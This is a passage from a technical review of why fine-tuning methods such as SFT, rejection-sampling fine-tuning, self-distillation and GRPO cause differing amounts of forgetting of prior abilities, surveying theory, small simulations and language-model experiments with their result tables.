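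They compare SFT on complete correct paths with self-distillation from a hint-conditioned teacher. In self-distillation, the model walks through the graph unaided, while a copy given the conceptual moves of a correct path supplies the target probabilities. Both methods provably learn a single task. SFT can approach perfect accuracy, but self-distillation retains some of the starting model's routine errors.

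When tasks arrive in sequence, self-distillation retains earlier tasks better than SFT. Self-distillation changes only the steps that the hints mention, and Uemura and Suzuki prove that the probability of a correct conceptual move learned on an earlier task never falls afterwards. SFT changes every step along the training path, so where a new task's routine steps conflict with those of an old, related task, the probability of the old paths involved goes to zero as training continues. In their simulation with four tasks, SFT lost much of its performance on the first three, while self-distillation maintained its performance on them.

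The argument relies heavily on the assumption that related tasks may conflict at routine steps but never at conceptual moves. The hints mention only conceptual moves, so any conflicts occur exactly where self-distillation makes no changes. Uemura and Suzuki call the assumption strong, and defend it by arguing that similar tasks tend to share their essential steps.

Neither half of the theory covers RFT. The self-distillation half has no filter, and the SFT half draws paths uniformly from all correct paths, regardless of which ones the model prefers. That difference matters most at the routine steps. In accepted samples, the model takes step v from a given state with probability proportional to π₀(v) times its chance of success after v. If every routine step leaves the same chance of success, filtering does not change the relative probabilities of these steps, and the expected first update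 there is zero. This cancellation does not occur with uniformly chosen demonstrations. Filtered samples might therefore avoid the overwriting, at least while they are fresh, but no theorem in the paper proves this.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), also from October, comes closer to covering filtered data, though only for a linear classifier that outputs a single token. It proves that SFT can cause forgetting even if every demonstration is correct, because the model also learns the demonstrations' style, a preference among equally correct outputs. Learning that preference can shift the boundary between right and wrong outputs on an older task. Exact policy gradients avoid this if the model starts with no such preference, since they raise the probabilities of all the equally correct outputs together. For each prompt, the expected gradient on fresh accepted samples points in the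 same direction as the exact policy gradient, so the same symmetry argument should apply to RFT that constantly resamples. Training on a finite sample of prompts breaks the symmetry somewhat, and the paper bounds the resulting error.

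## Small simulations of learning and forgetting

None of these theorems determines how much a trained network forgets for a given amount of drift. Measuring this takes many training runs with different methods and settings, each long enough to converge. Reinforcement learning on a language model is too expensive to repeat that often and hard to run to convergence, so Shenfeld and colleagues used a network small enough to train hundreds of times. The problem was also small enough for them to calculate the solution nearest the starting network and test whether training on it reduces forgetting.

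### Digits and clothes

Their task, ParityMNIST, uses MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The network sees an image and outputs one of ten digit labels. Any label with the same parity as the digit counts as correct, so for a picture of a 4, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Many policies can therefore score 100%, just as several methods solve the pencil problem.

The network has three layers and takes as input an image plus one extra number, +1 for digits and −1 for FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures in ten classes. Both tasks use the same ten outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues pre-trained the network on 500 images from each collection, giving each digit a random label of the correct parity. They then fine-tuned it on parity alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on FashionMNIST.

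The experiment compared GRPO, with and without a KL penalty, with SFT on several sets of labels. One set labels every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another randomly labels each even digit 0 or 4 and each odd digit 1 or 5. Training used 15 learning rates, two schedules and one or two passes over the data, which, with checkpoints saved along the way, gave about 500 models per method. As parity accuracy rose, clothing accuracy fell much more slowly with GRPO than with SFT on these arbitrary labels.

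### What predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues then fitted a curve to predict forgetting from each of several measures of how far the network had moved. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Change from the starting network | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(start ‖ trained) on digits | 0.96 |
| KL(trained ‖ start) on digits | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
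| Euclidean distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Weights, by three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Activations inside the network, by two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

The results for GRPO and SFT fell on a single curve when plotted against KL(start ‖ trained). The two arbitrary labelings gave different trade-offs between parity and clothing accuracy, but their results lay on the same curve. The individual training steps that changed the KL on digits most also tended to point in the direction that raises the error on clothes.

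Many of the 500 models are successive checkpoints of the same run, and drift and forgetting both tend to grow during a run, so some correlation is unavoidable. However, weights also move further during a run, and weight change predicted forgetting much less well. The 0.03 gap between the two KL directions is weak evidence for preferring one, given how differently they behave as accuracy approaches 100%.

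The relationship is weaker in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues report an R² of 0.71 in their language-model experiments. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 across their models and methods, which corresponds to an R² of 0.27 for a linear fit.

### Labels close to the network's own guesses

If drift on the new task determines forgetting, SFT should forget little when its labels require little drift. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated, for each image, the always-correct distribution nearest to the starting network's probabilities and sampled training labels from it. By the projection lemma, that distribution is the network's own guesses with the wrong ones filtered out, so the experiment amounts to single-round RFT on a very small problem. SFT on these labels gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting of any method, keeping more clothing accuracy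 than GRPO did.

They also used SFT to train a network on labels generated by a GRPO-trained one, and the new network matched GRPO's trade-off to within noise. So SFT did worse than GRPO, as well as it, or better, depending only on the labels. This is good evidence that, in this setting, forgetting depends on the distribution the network learns and not on the algorithm used to train it.

The lemma also gives the extra drift that the arbitrary labels require. If the starting network spreads its correct guesses evenly over the five right labels, as its pre-training encouraged, using only two of them adds ln(5/2), or 0.92 nats, to the smallest possible drift, and using only one adds ln 5, or 1.61 nats.

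Another possible explanation is that evenly spread labels are close to the pre-training labels and introduce no new preference among the network's outputs. Output 0 also stands for a T-shirt, so raising it for every even digit probably also raises it for some clothes. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* describes this kind of damage in a linear classifier. The labels with the smallest KL are also the ones without a new preference, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

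Filtering is also unusually easy on ParityMNIST. A random guess has the right parity half the time, so getting an accepted label takes about two draws even from an untrained network. With only ten possible labels, a modest number of samples also reproduces the filtered distribution well. Neither is true of long written solutions, which may partly explain why single-round RFT did so well here but caused heavy forgetting in Chen and colleagues' language models.

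### When the network starts with only the old task

The result for reinforcement learning depends on how the network starts. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a three-layer network on FashionMNIST alone and then used GRPO to teach it ParityMNIST. The network learned parity almost perfectly, but its accuracy on FashionMNIST fell from 88.7% to 16.7%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

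GRPO trains on the network's own samples, so on-policy data did not prevent forgetting here. The results probably differ because Shenfeld and colleagues' network had already learned to handle digits and clothes together, while this one had to build parity out of features it had learned for clothes. A language model usually has some experience of a new task, so the joint start is more realistic for most fine-tuning. The clothes-only start is a better analogy for material that is truly new to the model.

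Kumar and colleagues also tried twelve methods that change the optimizer or limit how the weights move. The best of these kept clothing accuracy at only about 50%, which fits the finding that weight change predicts forgetting poorly. Replaying clothing images kept accuracy at 86.6%. Penalizing changes in the network's outputs on random inputs worked about as well, at 86.4%, and needed no clothing data.

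### One bell curve or two

In Chen and colleagues' simulation, which has no neural network, an answer is a number on a line and a policy is a bell curve or a mixture of two. The target policy has 75% of its probability in an "old" bell curve centred at −3, which represents existing knowledge, and 25% in a "new" one centred at 3.5. Retention is the fraction of the area under the old part of the target that the learner's curve also covers, and acquisition is the same fraction for the new part.

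The stand-in for SFT fits samples only from the new part. The stand-in for reinforcement learning draws its own samples and minimizes KL(π ‖ target), where the target includes the old part.

When the learner is a single bell curve that starts on the old part, SFT forgets slightly less than reinforcement learning. By the time the overlap with the new part has risen by 0.9, SFT has lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old part and reinforcement learning has lost 0.70. SFT stretches the curve towards the new samples, so some of it stays on the old part. In reinforcement learning, KL(π ‖ target) penalizes the curve for covering the nearly empty stretch between the two parts, so the curve stays narrower and more of it moves to the new part.

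The order reverses when the learner has two bell curves, one near the old part with 75% of the weight and a spare one centred at 0.5. Reinforcement learning now forgets less than SFT. It moves the spare curve to 3.5 and leaves the other largely intact. SFT stretches the spare curve and then shifts weight to it from the old one, losing 0.12 of the old overlap. A lower learning rate avoids this loss, but the learner then fails to reach the new part.

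*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* explains why SFT takes weight from the old curve. Let β be the old curve's share of the probability. Once the spare curve fits the new samples and the two curves barely overlap, the remaining SFT loss is ln[1/(1 − β)]. This is 1.39 nats at β = 0.75 and reaches zero only at β = 0. With enough training, the old curve would vanish even though the learner had a perfect copy of it. Chen and colleagues stopped at a gain of 0.9, so the loss of 0.12 would have kept growing with more training.

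The same paper proves that if a fraction λ of the SFT data comes from the old part, the best value of β is λ. SFT forgets in this simulation because its data leave out the old part, which the other learner's target includes. That learner also receives the target's exact density at every number it samples, which is far more information than a checker's pass or fail.

Chen and colleagues say only that the two-curve case is "arguably" closer to real language models, but much of their explanation depends on this. The simulation has no prompts, so old and new answers compete for the same probability. In a language model, the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1 separately, so learning to answer chemistry questions doesn't directly take probability from answers to arithmetic questions. Any damage to arithmetic has to come through shared parameters. In the two-curve learner, old and new answers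 share almost no parameters, since each curve has its own centre and width and only the weight connects them. They share all of them in the one-curve learner, and a real network lies somewhere between the two.

Even with two curves, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting when the spare curve started four to six units from its target instead of three. For a language model, the rough equivalent is a task on which its own answers rarely succeed. Few samples are accepted on such a task, so on-policy training may give the least protection against forgetting on the tasks that need the most sampling.

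### A language model with four-token answers

In *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) built a small model in which the two tasks do share parameters. The model has no filter, and the student learns from a copy of itself that is conditioned on a hint.

Answers are four tokens long and the vocabulary has eight tokens, so there are 1 + 8 + 64 + 512 = 585 points at which the model chooses a next token. At each point, a fixed list of 64 numbers stands in for the internal state of a large network. Training changes only the output layer, which turns these numbers into probabilities. Both tasks use that layer, so learning the new task also changes behaviour on the old one.

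Zuin and colleagues varied how confident the starting model was in its existing behaviour, how much the hint helped the teacher, and how similar the two tasks' internal states were. They scored retention by how closely the old-task probabilities still matched the original ones, with 100 points for a perfect match.

Task similarity had a large effect on forgetting. With a teacher that slowly followed the student, performance on the old task fell by 20 to 23 points when the two tasks' states were perpendicular at every point, and by 40 when they were identical. Forgetting still occurred in the perpendicular case because only states at the same point were made perpendicular. With 585 points and 64 dimensions, states at different points inevitably overlap.

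They made the same comparisons in 1,200 language-model runs, and three trends appeared in both:

- Training on answers written by the teacher instead of the student helped acquisition most when the new task contradicted the model's existing behaviour. It made little difference to retention.
- Letting the teacher's weights follow the student's improved acquisition up to a point and then reduced it. In the small model, the gain was 24.1 points with a fixed teacher, 28.8 at the best rate and 10.5 at a rate eight times faster. The loss on the old task grew from 24.3 to 28.7 and then 36.9 points.
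- The better KL direction for retention varied. KL(student ‖ teacher) retained more in Qwen2.5 7B but not in Ministral 3 3B, two open-weight models. The small model could reproduce either pattern, depending on the strength of the hint and the similarity of the tasks.

The third trend counts against any general claim that the direction of the KL divergence explains retention. The first trend is weaker evidence against on-policy data, because both sets of answers came from copies of the same model and neither resembled text from an unrelated source.

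The small model did not fully reproduce the language models' results. On tasks that contradicted existing behaviour, such as arithmetic in base nine, teacher-written answers raised acquisition by a median of 8 points in the language models, and no setting of the small model produced an advantage that large. Zuin and colleagues suggest that changes in the internal states, which their model holds fixed, may explain the gap. They also did not measure the three adjustable quantities in the language models, and a model with three free settings can fit several patterns even if its explanation of them is wrong.

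They checked one of the links indirectly by measuring, on a task with rotated compass directions, how much probability the hinted teacher gave to the correct next move after text that used the ordinary directions. In Qwen, this probability was 0.15, compared with 0.48 on the same task without the rotation. The corresponding quantity in the small model falls from 0.82 to 0.47 as the starting model's confidence rises.

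### Long text and overlapping skills

Answers in these simulations are at most a few tokens long, so the simulations leave out most of the risk that training on a few stored texts pulls the model towards their exact wording. They also barely reflect the compute that sampling takes, because Zuin and colleagues calculate the probability of every prefix exactly, and in ParityMNIST it takes few attempts to sample a correct label.

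Each simulation also has only one old task, and the new task doesn't depend on it. A language model uses many of its old skills while learning a new one. Solving a word problem, for example, requires reading, following instructions and arithmetic. Training on word problems could therefore strengthen some old skills while damaging others that it doesn't use, such as refusing dangerous requests, and a single forgetting score cannot show both effects.

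Overlap also affects whether drift on the new task is a useful warning sign. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* argues that penalizing drift on new prompts protects old tasks only if the old and new data are close enough. The digit and clothing datasets both contain small greyscale images and share ten outputs, so a change in the model's behavior on one can easily appear on the other. Chemistry questions and requests for dangerous information may have much less in common.

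## Language-model experiments on retention after filtered self-training

In the digit simulation, training once on a stored set of the network's own filtered guesses preserved more prior accuracy than reinforcement learning did. Experiments with language models have not reproduced that result. Small models trained on answers they had generated beforehand sometimes forgot as much as models trained to imitate a larger one. Most of the protection against forgetting appeared only when the model generated new answers during training.

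### Four sources of training answers

The most direct comparison comes from Chen and colleagues. They used four instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and trained each on one of three tasks:

- IFEval, which tests whether a reply follows checkable instructions such as a word limit (13,000 training prompts)
- MMLU, multiple-choice questions on general knowledge (12,000 prompts)
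- Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target (10,000 prompts)

They measured forgetting as the average loss on the two tasks they had not trained on, on the MATH set of competition problems, and on two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. They included safety because fine-tuning often erodes it.

Llama 3.3 70B wrote the training answers for SFT, and its wrong answers were removed. For single-round RFT, the starting model wrote five answers per prompt, and every correct one went into the training set. SFT and single-round RFT therefore used the same filter and differed mainly in which model wrote the answers. Iterated RFT collected new answers at the start of each epoch, or pass over the prompts, while GRPO generated five answers per prompt at every step.

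The table gives the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points, for the two smallest models. A negative number is an improvement.

| Model and new task | SFT | Single-round RFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
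| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

The average losses are about 21 points for SFT, 17 for single-round RFT and half a point for GRPO. In three of the six cases, the model lost more when trained on its own answers than when trained on the larger model's. Chen and colleagues also found that where single-round RFT gained about as much as GRPO on the new task, it lost far more on the other tasks.

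So training a model on answers it wrote itself isn't enough to ensure that it retains its earlier capabilities. This was partly predictable from the mathematics, because samples from the starting model are on-policy only at the first training step.

SFT on Countdown drastically reduced win rates on AlpacaEval, which scores chat replies by how often they beat GPT-4's, while GRPO on the same task changed them little. Llama 3.1 8B started with a win rate of 41.6%, which fell to 0.0% after SFT but was 42.0% after GRPO. Qwen 2.5 7B started at 36.5% and fell to 0.4% with SFT and 34.6% with GRPO. A model that had only lost some knowledge would still win occasionally, so a rate of zero suggests that Llama had started to answer ordinary requests in the wrong form.

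### Writing new answers during training

Chen and colleagues tested iterated RFT on the two Qwen models, with IFEval and MMLU as the new tasks, and added rounds until it matched SFT's accuracy. Compared with GRPO, iterated RFT reached similar or higher accuracy with mild or no forgetting.

The answers did not have to be very fresh for this to work. If 60% of the five answers per prompt are correct, one round on MMLU has 36,000 training examples, or about 280 steps at the paper's batch size of 128. By the end of such a round, the model is training on answers generated by an earlier, noticeably different version of itself.

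This is the best evidence that resampling protects earlier abilities, but it covers only four combinations of model and task. It leaves out Countdown, which caused heavy losses, and the Llama models, which had generally lost more than the Qwen ones. Resampled answers are also different in two ways: they are closer to what the current model would write, and they are new text, whereas single-round RFT trained on the same stored answers twice. Drawing twice as many answers from the starting model and training on each once would separate the two effects, but Chen and colleagues did not run that comparison.

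At its extreme, RFT draws new answers at every step, which amounts to REINFORCE when rewards are pass/fail. Chen and colleagues ran REINFORCE on the two larger models to test whether GRPO's comparison of answers within a group prevented forgetting. Each cell gives the gain on the new task, then the loss on the others.

| Model and new task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
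| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Models trained with REINFORCE often learned less than those trained with the other methods, and a model that learns little has less opportunity to forget. The fairest comparison is therefore Qwen on Countdown, where REINFORCE gained slightly more than SFT and lost nothing on other tasks, while SFT lost 29.2 points. On IFEval, however, Qwen lost about half a point on other tasks for each point it gained with REINFORCE, compared with less than a quarter of a point with SFT.

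A penalty on KL divergence from the starting model could also explain these results, since it would keep the model close to its starting point regardless of how recently the answers were sampled. The GRPO runs used a penalty with a coefficient of 0.05, but the paper does not say whether the REINFORCE runs used one. Removing it from GRPO made little difference to the trade-off, except for the Llama models on IFEval, so a penalty in the REINFORCE runs would probably not explain the MMLU and Countdown results. It could matter for Llama on IFEval, where REINFORCE also caused the most forgetting.

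Shenfeld and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by using no KL penalty. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on chemistry questions with four methods, chosen to separate the effect of fresh answers from the effect of learning from wrong ones:

| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own fresh answers | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Stored answers from other models | SFT | SimPO |

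SimPO trains a model to prefer a good answer to a bad one. In this experiment, the good answers were the SFT data, which GPT-4o had written, and an external model supplied the bad ones. "1–0 Reinforce" gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong ones 0, so it too is RFT with new samples at every step.

1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like SFT. The two methods that used fresh answers also reached the same accuracy on chemistry with less drift. RFT therefore kept its protection in this setting even though it discards wrong answers. The test used one model and one task, but Shenfeld and colleagues tried many combinations of learning rate and other settings and compared the best trade-offs, so a poor choice of settings for SFT probably does not explain the result.

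They measured forgetting on six benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. When they trained the same model on mathematics or on using software tools, GRPO left these scores nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most steeply after training on mathematics. With SFT, Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters started from different levels of ability but faced the same trade-off on the chemistry questions.

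The four-way test shows that fresh correct answers are enough to limit forgetting. It does not include stored answers from the model itself, which single-round RFT uses. Chen and colleagues provide the evidence that stored answers may not be enough.

### How well drift predicts the loss

Drift on the new task predicts forgetting less well in language models than in the digit simulation (R² of 0.71 versus 0.96). Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in their estimates of both drift and accuracy.

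Noise may not be the whole reason. Chen and colleagues estimated the same divergence from 100 prompts per task for their two smallest models. GRPO always had the smallest drift and the smallest loss, as the rule predicts. But between SFT and single-round RFT, the method with more drift had the smaller loss in four of the six cases, though in one of those the losses differed by only about a point. On MMLU, for example, Qwen drifted by 9.2 and lost 11.9 points with SFT, but drifted by 3.0 and lost 14.0 points with single-round RFT.

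After GRPO on the same task, Llama 3.2 1B had drifted slightly more than Qwen (4.1 versus 3.0) but lost only 0.3 points, far less than Qwen. Comparisons between different models are rough, but a gap this large is hard to reconcile with the claim that drift alone determines forgetting.

So for RFT, a small divergence on the new prompts does not reliably indicate that the model has retained its prior capabilities. Training on the model's own stored answers reduced drift in five of the six comparisons with SFT, but often without improving retention.

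### Filtered answers from a trained relative

RFT cannot start if the model never solves the task. In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) cut photographs into nine tiles, shuffled them, and asked Qwen2.5-VL models, which read both images and text, for the original order. Before fine-tuning, the models solved none of the 100 test puzzles, so a filter for complete solutions would probably have left almost nothing to train on.

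GRPO could begin learning because its reward gave partial credit for each tile in the right place. After 27,360 steps, the 3B model solved 66% of the test puzzles and the 7B model solved 75%. Zhang and colleagues then had the GRPO-trained models solve the training puzzles, kept the correct solutions (about 65%), and fine-tuned the original models on them. This is rejection sampling in which the teacher is a more capable model trained from the original one, so it lies between self-distillation and ordinary distillation.

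They compared it with SFT on the answers alone and with SFT on reasoning written by GPT-4o. Retention below means accuracy on RefCOCO, where a model must locate the object that a phrase describes.

| Training data or method | 3B: puzzles | 3B: RefCOCO | 7B: puzzles | 7B: RefCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 88.8 | 0 | 90.0 |
| GRPO | 66 | 88.4 | 75 | 89.4 |
| Answers without reasoning | 53 | 6.1 | 80 | 32.9 |
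| GPT-4o's reasoning | 70 | 74.2 | 78 | 52.5 |
| Filtered GRPO-model answers | 70 | 84.6 | 81 | 81.4 |

Filtering the related model's answers recovered most of the ability that models lost when trained on the other two datasets. The models still lost 4 to 9 points, compared with less than one point under GRPO.

Scores fell most on RefCOCO because its answers are coordinates, which look like the list of tile numbers in a puzzle solution. After training on bare answers, the model often replied to a RefCOCO question with a plain list of numbers instead of a labelled box. The drop was smaller on DocVQA, which tests document reading. The 3B model scored 92.8% there before training, 81.6% after training on bare answers and 89.8% after training on the filtered ones.

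Confusion about answer format can greatly lower a model's benchmark score even when the underlying ability is intact. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore also compared models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training, using a similarity score where 1 means no change. At similar accuracy on the new task, GRPO-trained models scored 0.94 and SFT models 0.56, so SFT had changed much more than the format of the answers.

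The pattern in the jigsaw experiments also held for text. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on competition-style mathematics, again comparing GRPO with training on three fixed datasets.

| Training data or method | New mathematics | GSM8K | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.1 | 90.1 | 66.6 | 80.6 |
| GRPO | 49.3 | 90.2 | 64.8 | 80.5 |
| Answers without reasoning | 30.3 | 21.8 | 26.4 | 57.2 |
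| GPT-4o's reasoning | 45.0 | 85.8 | 57.2 | 64.4 |
| Filtered GRPO-model answers | 53.4 | 90.3 | 66.4 | 80.0 |

GSM8K and MATH-500 are mathematics tests, so IFEval is the better measure of unrelated abilities. The model's IFEval score fell 16.2 points after training on GPT-4o's reasoning and 0.6 points after training on the filtered answers. Training on a stored dataset can therefore preserve old abilities about as well as GRPO and teach the new task slightly better. A smaller experiment with science questions and the 3B model gave a similar ranking on GSM8K, where scores fell 14.6 points with bare answers, 9.9 with GPT-4o's reasoning and 2.7 with filtered answers.

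GPT-4o's text may be unusually poor training data, however. Zhang and colleagues gave it the correct answer and asked for a short, cautiously worded sketch that made the answer seem natural. They were therefore comparing solutions that one model found with explanations that another model wrote already knowing the answer. Training on the 70B model's answers, as Chen and colleagues did, is closer to what people usually mean by imitating a stronger model.

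#### Familiar text

Zhang and colleagues attribute the better retention to how predictable the text is to the starting model. They measured this by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. The two pencil solutions, at about 0.30 nats per token, have a perplexity of 1.35. The GRPO-trained models' reasoning had markedly lower perplexity under the starting models than GPT-4o's did.

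Their explanation for why this matters starts from a small calculation. If one gradient step with learning rate η raises the probability of text u, the log-probability of another text v changes by about

η ∇log π(u) · ∇log π(v).

The expression is symmetric in u and v, so if learning v earlier made u more likely, learning u now should also make v more likely. Zhang and colleagues reason that earlier training made low-perplexity text likely, so further training on such text should do little harm to what the model learned then.

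The calculation is sound for small steps, but it isn't enough to establish the conclusion, because a sentence can be predictable just because its wording is common, with no connection to the ability at risk. The reported measurements do support the idea. The perplexity of the model's original RefCOCO answers rose steadily during training on GPT-4o's reasoning, but during training on the filtered answers it fell for the 3B model and stayed low for the 7B model.

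Another of their experiments suggests that familiarity can matter more than whether the reasoning succeeded. They stopped GRPO after one epoch, when the models solved fewer than 5% of the puzzles, collected the models' reasoning, and attached the correct answer to it. Nearly all of that reasoning must have come from failed attempts, so it mostly doesn't lead to the answer that follows it. Training the original models on this data still brought them to 84% and 79% on the test puzzles, with RefCOCO scores of 84.5 and 86.0. The data preserved RefCOCO performance as well as the properly filtered answers did in the 3B model, and better in the 7B model.

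### Samples from earlier checkpoints

*TMS* (trajectory-mixed supervision) collects training answers from several versions of the model without filtering them. It first runs ordinary SFT and saves ten checkpoints, each of which generates one answer to every prompt. A fresh copy of the starting model then trains on a mix of 25% original reference answers and 75% checkpoint answers.

The early checkpoints write much like the starting model, and the later ones have learned more of the task. This is meant to give the student examples close to its current behaviour throughout training, without it having to generate them during training. *TMS* reports better retention than both SFT and an iterated form of SFT, but worse retention than reinforcement learning.

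On MATH, the new task, the method kept more variety than SFT. The table lists single-answer accuracy, pass@100, and the entropy of the final answers, which is higher when repeated samples disagree more.

| Method | Single answer | Pass@100 | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.1% | 62.0% | 2.45 |
| SFT | 62.4% | 66.0% | 0.85 |
| GRPO | 63.5% | 73.9% | 1.35 |
| TMS | 62.8% | 74.0% | 1.28 |

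All three trained models are about equally accurate on one attempt, but the SFT model solves fewer problems when given a hundred attempts at each. Imitating one reference solution per problem makes the model less likely to produce other valid ones. Training on the checkpoints' answers restores some of that variety.

*TMS* attributes forgetting to a growing mismatch between a changing model and fixed reference answers, and tracks the mismatch by the loss on reference answers the model has not seen. Its own figures for Qwen 2.5 1.5B fit this explanation only partly. During SFT on MATH, that loss fell until step 1,000 and rose afterwards. Accuracy on ARC-C, a set of science questions outside the training data, fell from 66.9% to 52.3% by step 1,000 and to 45.2% by step 5,000. Two thirds of the forgetting happened while the mismatch was still shrinking, so a trainer who waited for the loss to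 rise would have acted too late to prevent most of it.

The case for using near-policy answers doesn't depend on that explanation. If unfiltered checkpoint answers protect a model, the protection comes from the source of the text, and the filter mainly improves performance on the new task. These unfiltered answers also include errors, which may limit the method on tasks where the checkpoints are often wrong.

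### The reward-variance explanation

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, propose a different cause. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven visual question-answering tasks in sequence and measured how far the final score on each task was below its best. The average shortfall was 10.4 points for SFT and 2.3 for GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test of general knowledge, the score fell from 47.5% to 30.6% with SFT and rose to 48.3% with GRPO.

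The shortfalls may differ partly because GRPO learned less in the first place. On questions about medical images, SFT finished at 62.2% and GRPO at 41.3%. This problem doesn't affect the MMLU-Pro result, or the finding that SFT on all seven tasks at once, rather than in sequence, still lowered MMLU-Pro to 33.2%.

To explain the gap, Lai and colleagues define the forgetting risk of an update g as gᵀFg. The matrix F, called the Fisher information, measures how strongly each direction of change in the parameters affects the model's answers on old tasks. Under their assumptions, the average risk of a reinforcement-learning update is

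Var(r) × (risk of the SFT update) + a small error,

where Var(r) is the variance of the reward across the model's answers. For pass/fail rewards it is p(1 − p), so it is at most 0.25. At an acceptance rate of 0.9 it is 0.09. Reinforcement learning would then forget less because it makes smaller updates where they could do harm, particularly on prompts the model already handles well.

This account does not easily explain the results for GRPO. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so the average square of its weights is exactly 1 in any group with both right and wrong answers. The division cancels the variance that, on this account, should shrink the update. Yet GRPO caused about as little forgetting as RLOO, which omits the division and had a shortfall of 2.1 points.

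The experiments with fresh correct answers also count against the theory. 1–0 Reinforce gives each answer a weight of 1 or 0, so the average squared weight equals the acceptance rate, p. At p = 0.9, that is ten times their variance, but the method retained about as much as GRPO did. The REINFORCE results from Chen and colleagues agree, and both groups present their results as evidence against Lai and colleagues. Fine-tuning on the GRPO-trained models' answers is also hard for the theory to explain, since it weights every answer equally and still lost little.

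The learning rates give a simpler reason to doubt that reward variance produced the original gap. Lai and colleagues used 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 10⁻⁶ for reinforcement learning. Under plain gradient descent, the risk of a step grows with the square of the learning rate, so this difference alone would make an SFT step 100 times riskier, compared with a factor of four or more from the variance. Common optimizers rescale gradients, which changes these factors, but the two methods still used different learning rates.

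Their tests of the KL penalty are more relevant to RFT, which has no such penalty. Without it, GRPO averaged 59.5% on the seven tasks instead of 60.0%, so the penalty does not explain why performance on them was preserved. But training became unstable, and they had to restart it several times from earlier checkpoints. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, the score fell from 86.6% before training to 74.2% when the model reasoned before answering. With the penalty, it had risen to 88.5%. Training on freshly generated answers can therefore weaken some abilities even when average accuracy holds steady.

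### Why stored answers worked in one study and failed in another

Chen and colleagues found heavy forgetting after training on a fixed set of correct answers from the starting model. Zhang and colleagues found very little when the fixed set came from a GRPO-trained version of the starting model. The second set is further off-policy by the usual definition, so it should have caused more forgetting if staleness were the only factor.

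#### Step size

The learning rate clearly matters, and the jigsaw study nearly isolates its effect. Zhang and colleagues trained on the same filtered answers at learning rates of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁵. The higher rate roughly doubled the loss on RefCOCO, even though they measured it after about a tenth as many steps.

| Model | Learning rate | Steps | Puzzles | Loss on RefCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
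| 3B | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2,670 | 70% | 4.2 |
| 3B | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 300 | 64% | 8.3 |
| 7B | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3,000 | 81% | 8.6 |
| 7B | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 300 | 74% | 19.9 |

Chen and colleagues trained their two smallest models at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times the usual rate in the jigsaw study, so large steps could have caused much of the forgetting in those runs. They tested this for single-round RFT by lowering the rate to 10⁻⁵. The model forgot less but was less accurate on the new task, even after ten epochs instead of two. They tried only these two rates, and one in between might have given a better compromise.

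The learning rate can't be the only cause. Chen and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the 7B and 8B models, lower than the rate in the jigsaw study, and still found more forgetting from single-round RFT than from GRPO. Their appendix lists one learning rate for each model size, with no separate value for GRPO. If GRPO was also trained at 10⁻⁴, then a high rate is harmful only in combination with certain data.

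#### Source

Changing the source of the answers, with the training method and learning rate fixed, made a large difference in the jigsaw study. The difference persisted in mathematics across four learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵. This is good evidence that the source matters, subject to the reservation about GPT-4o's after-the-fact explanations.

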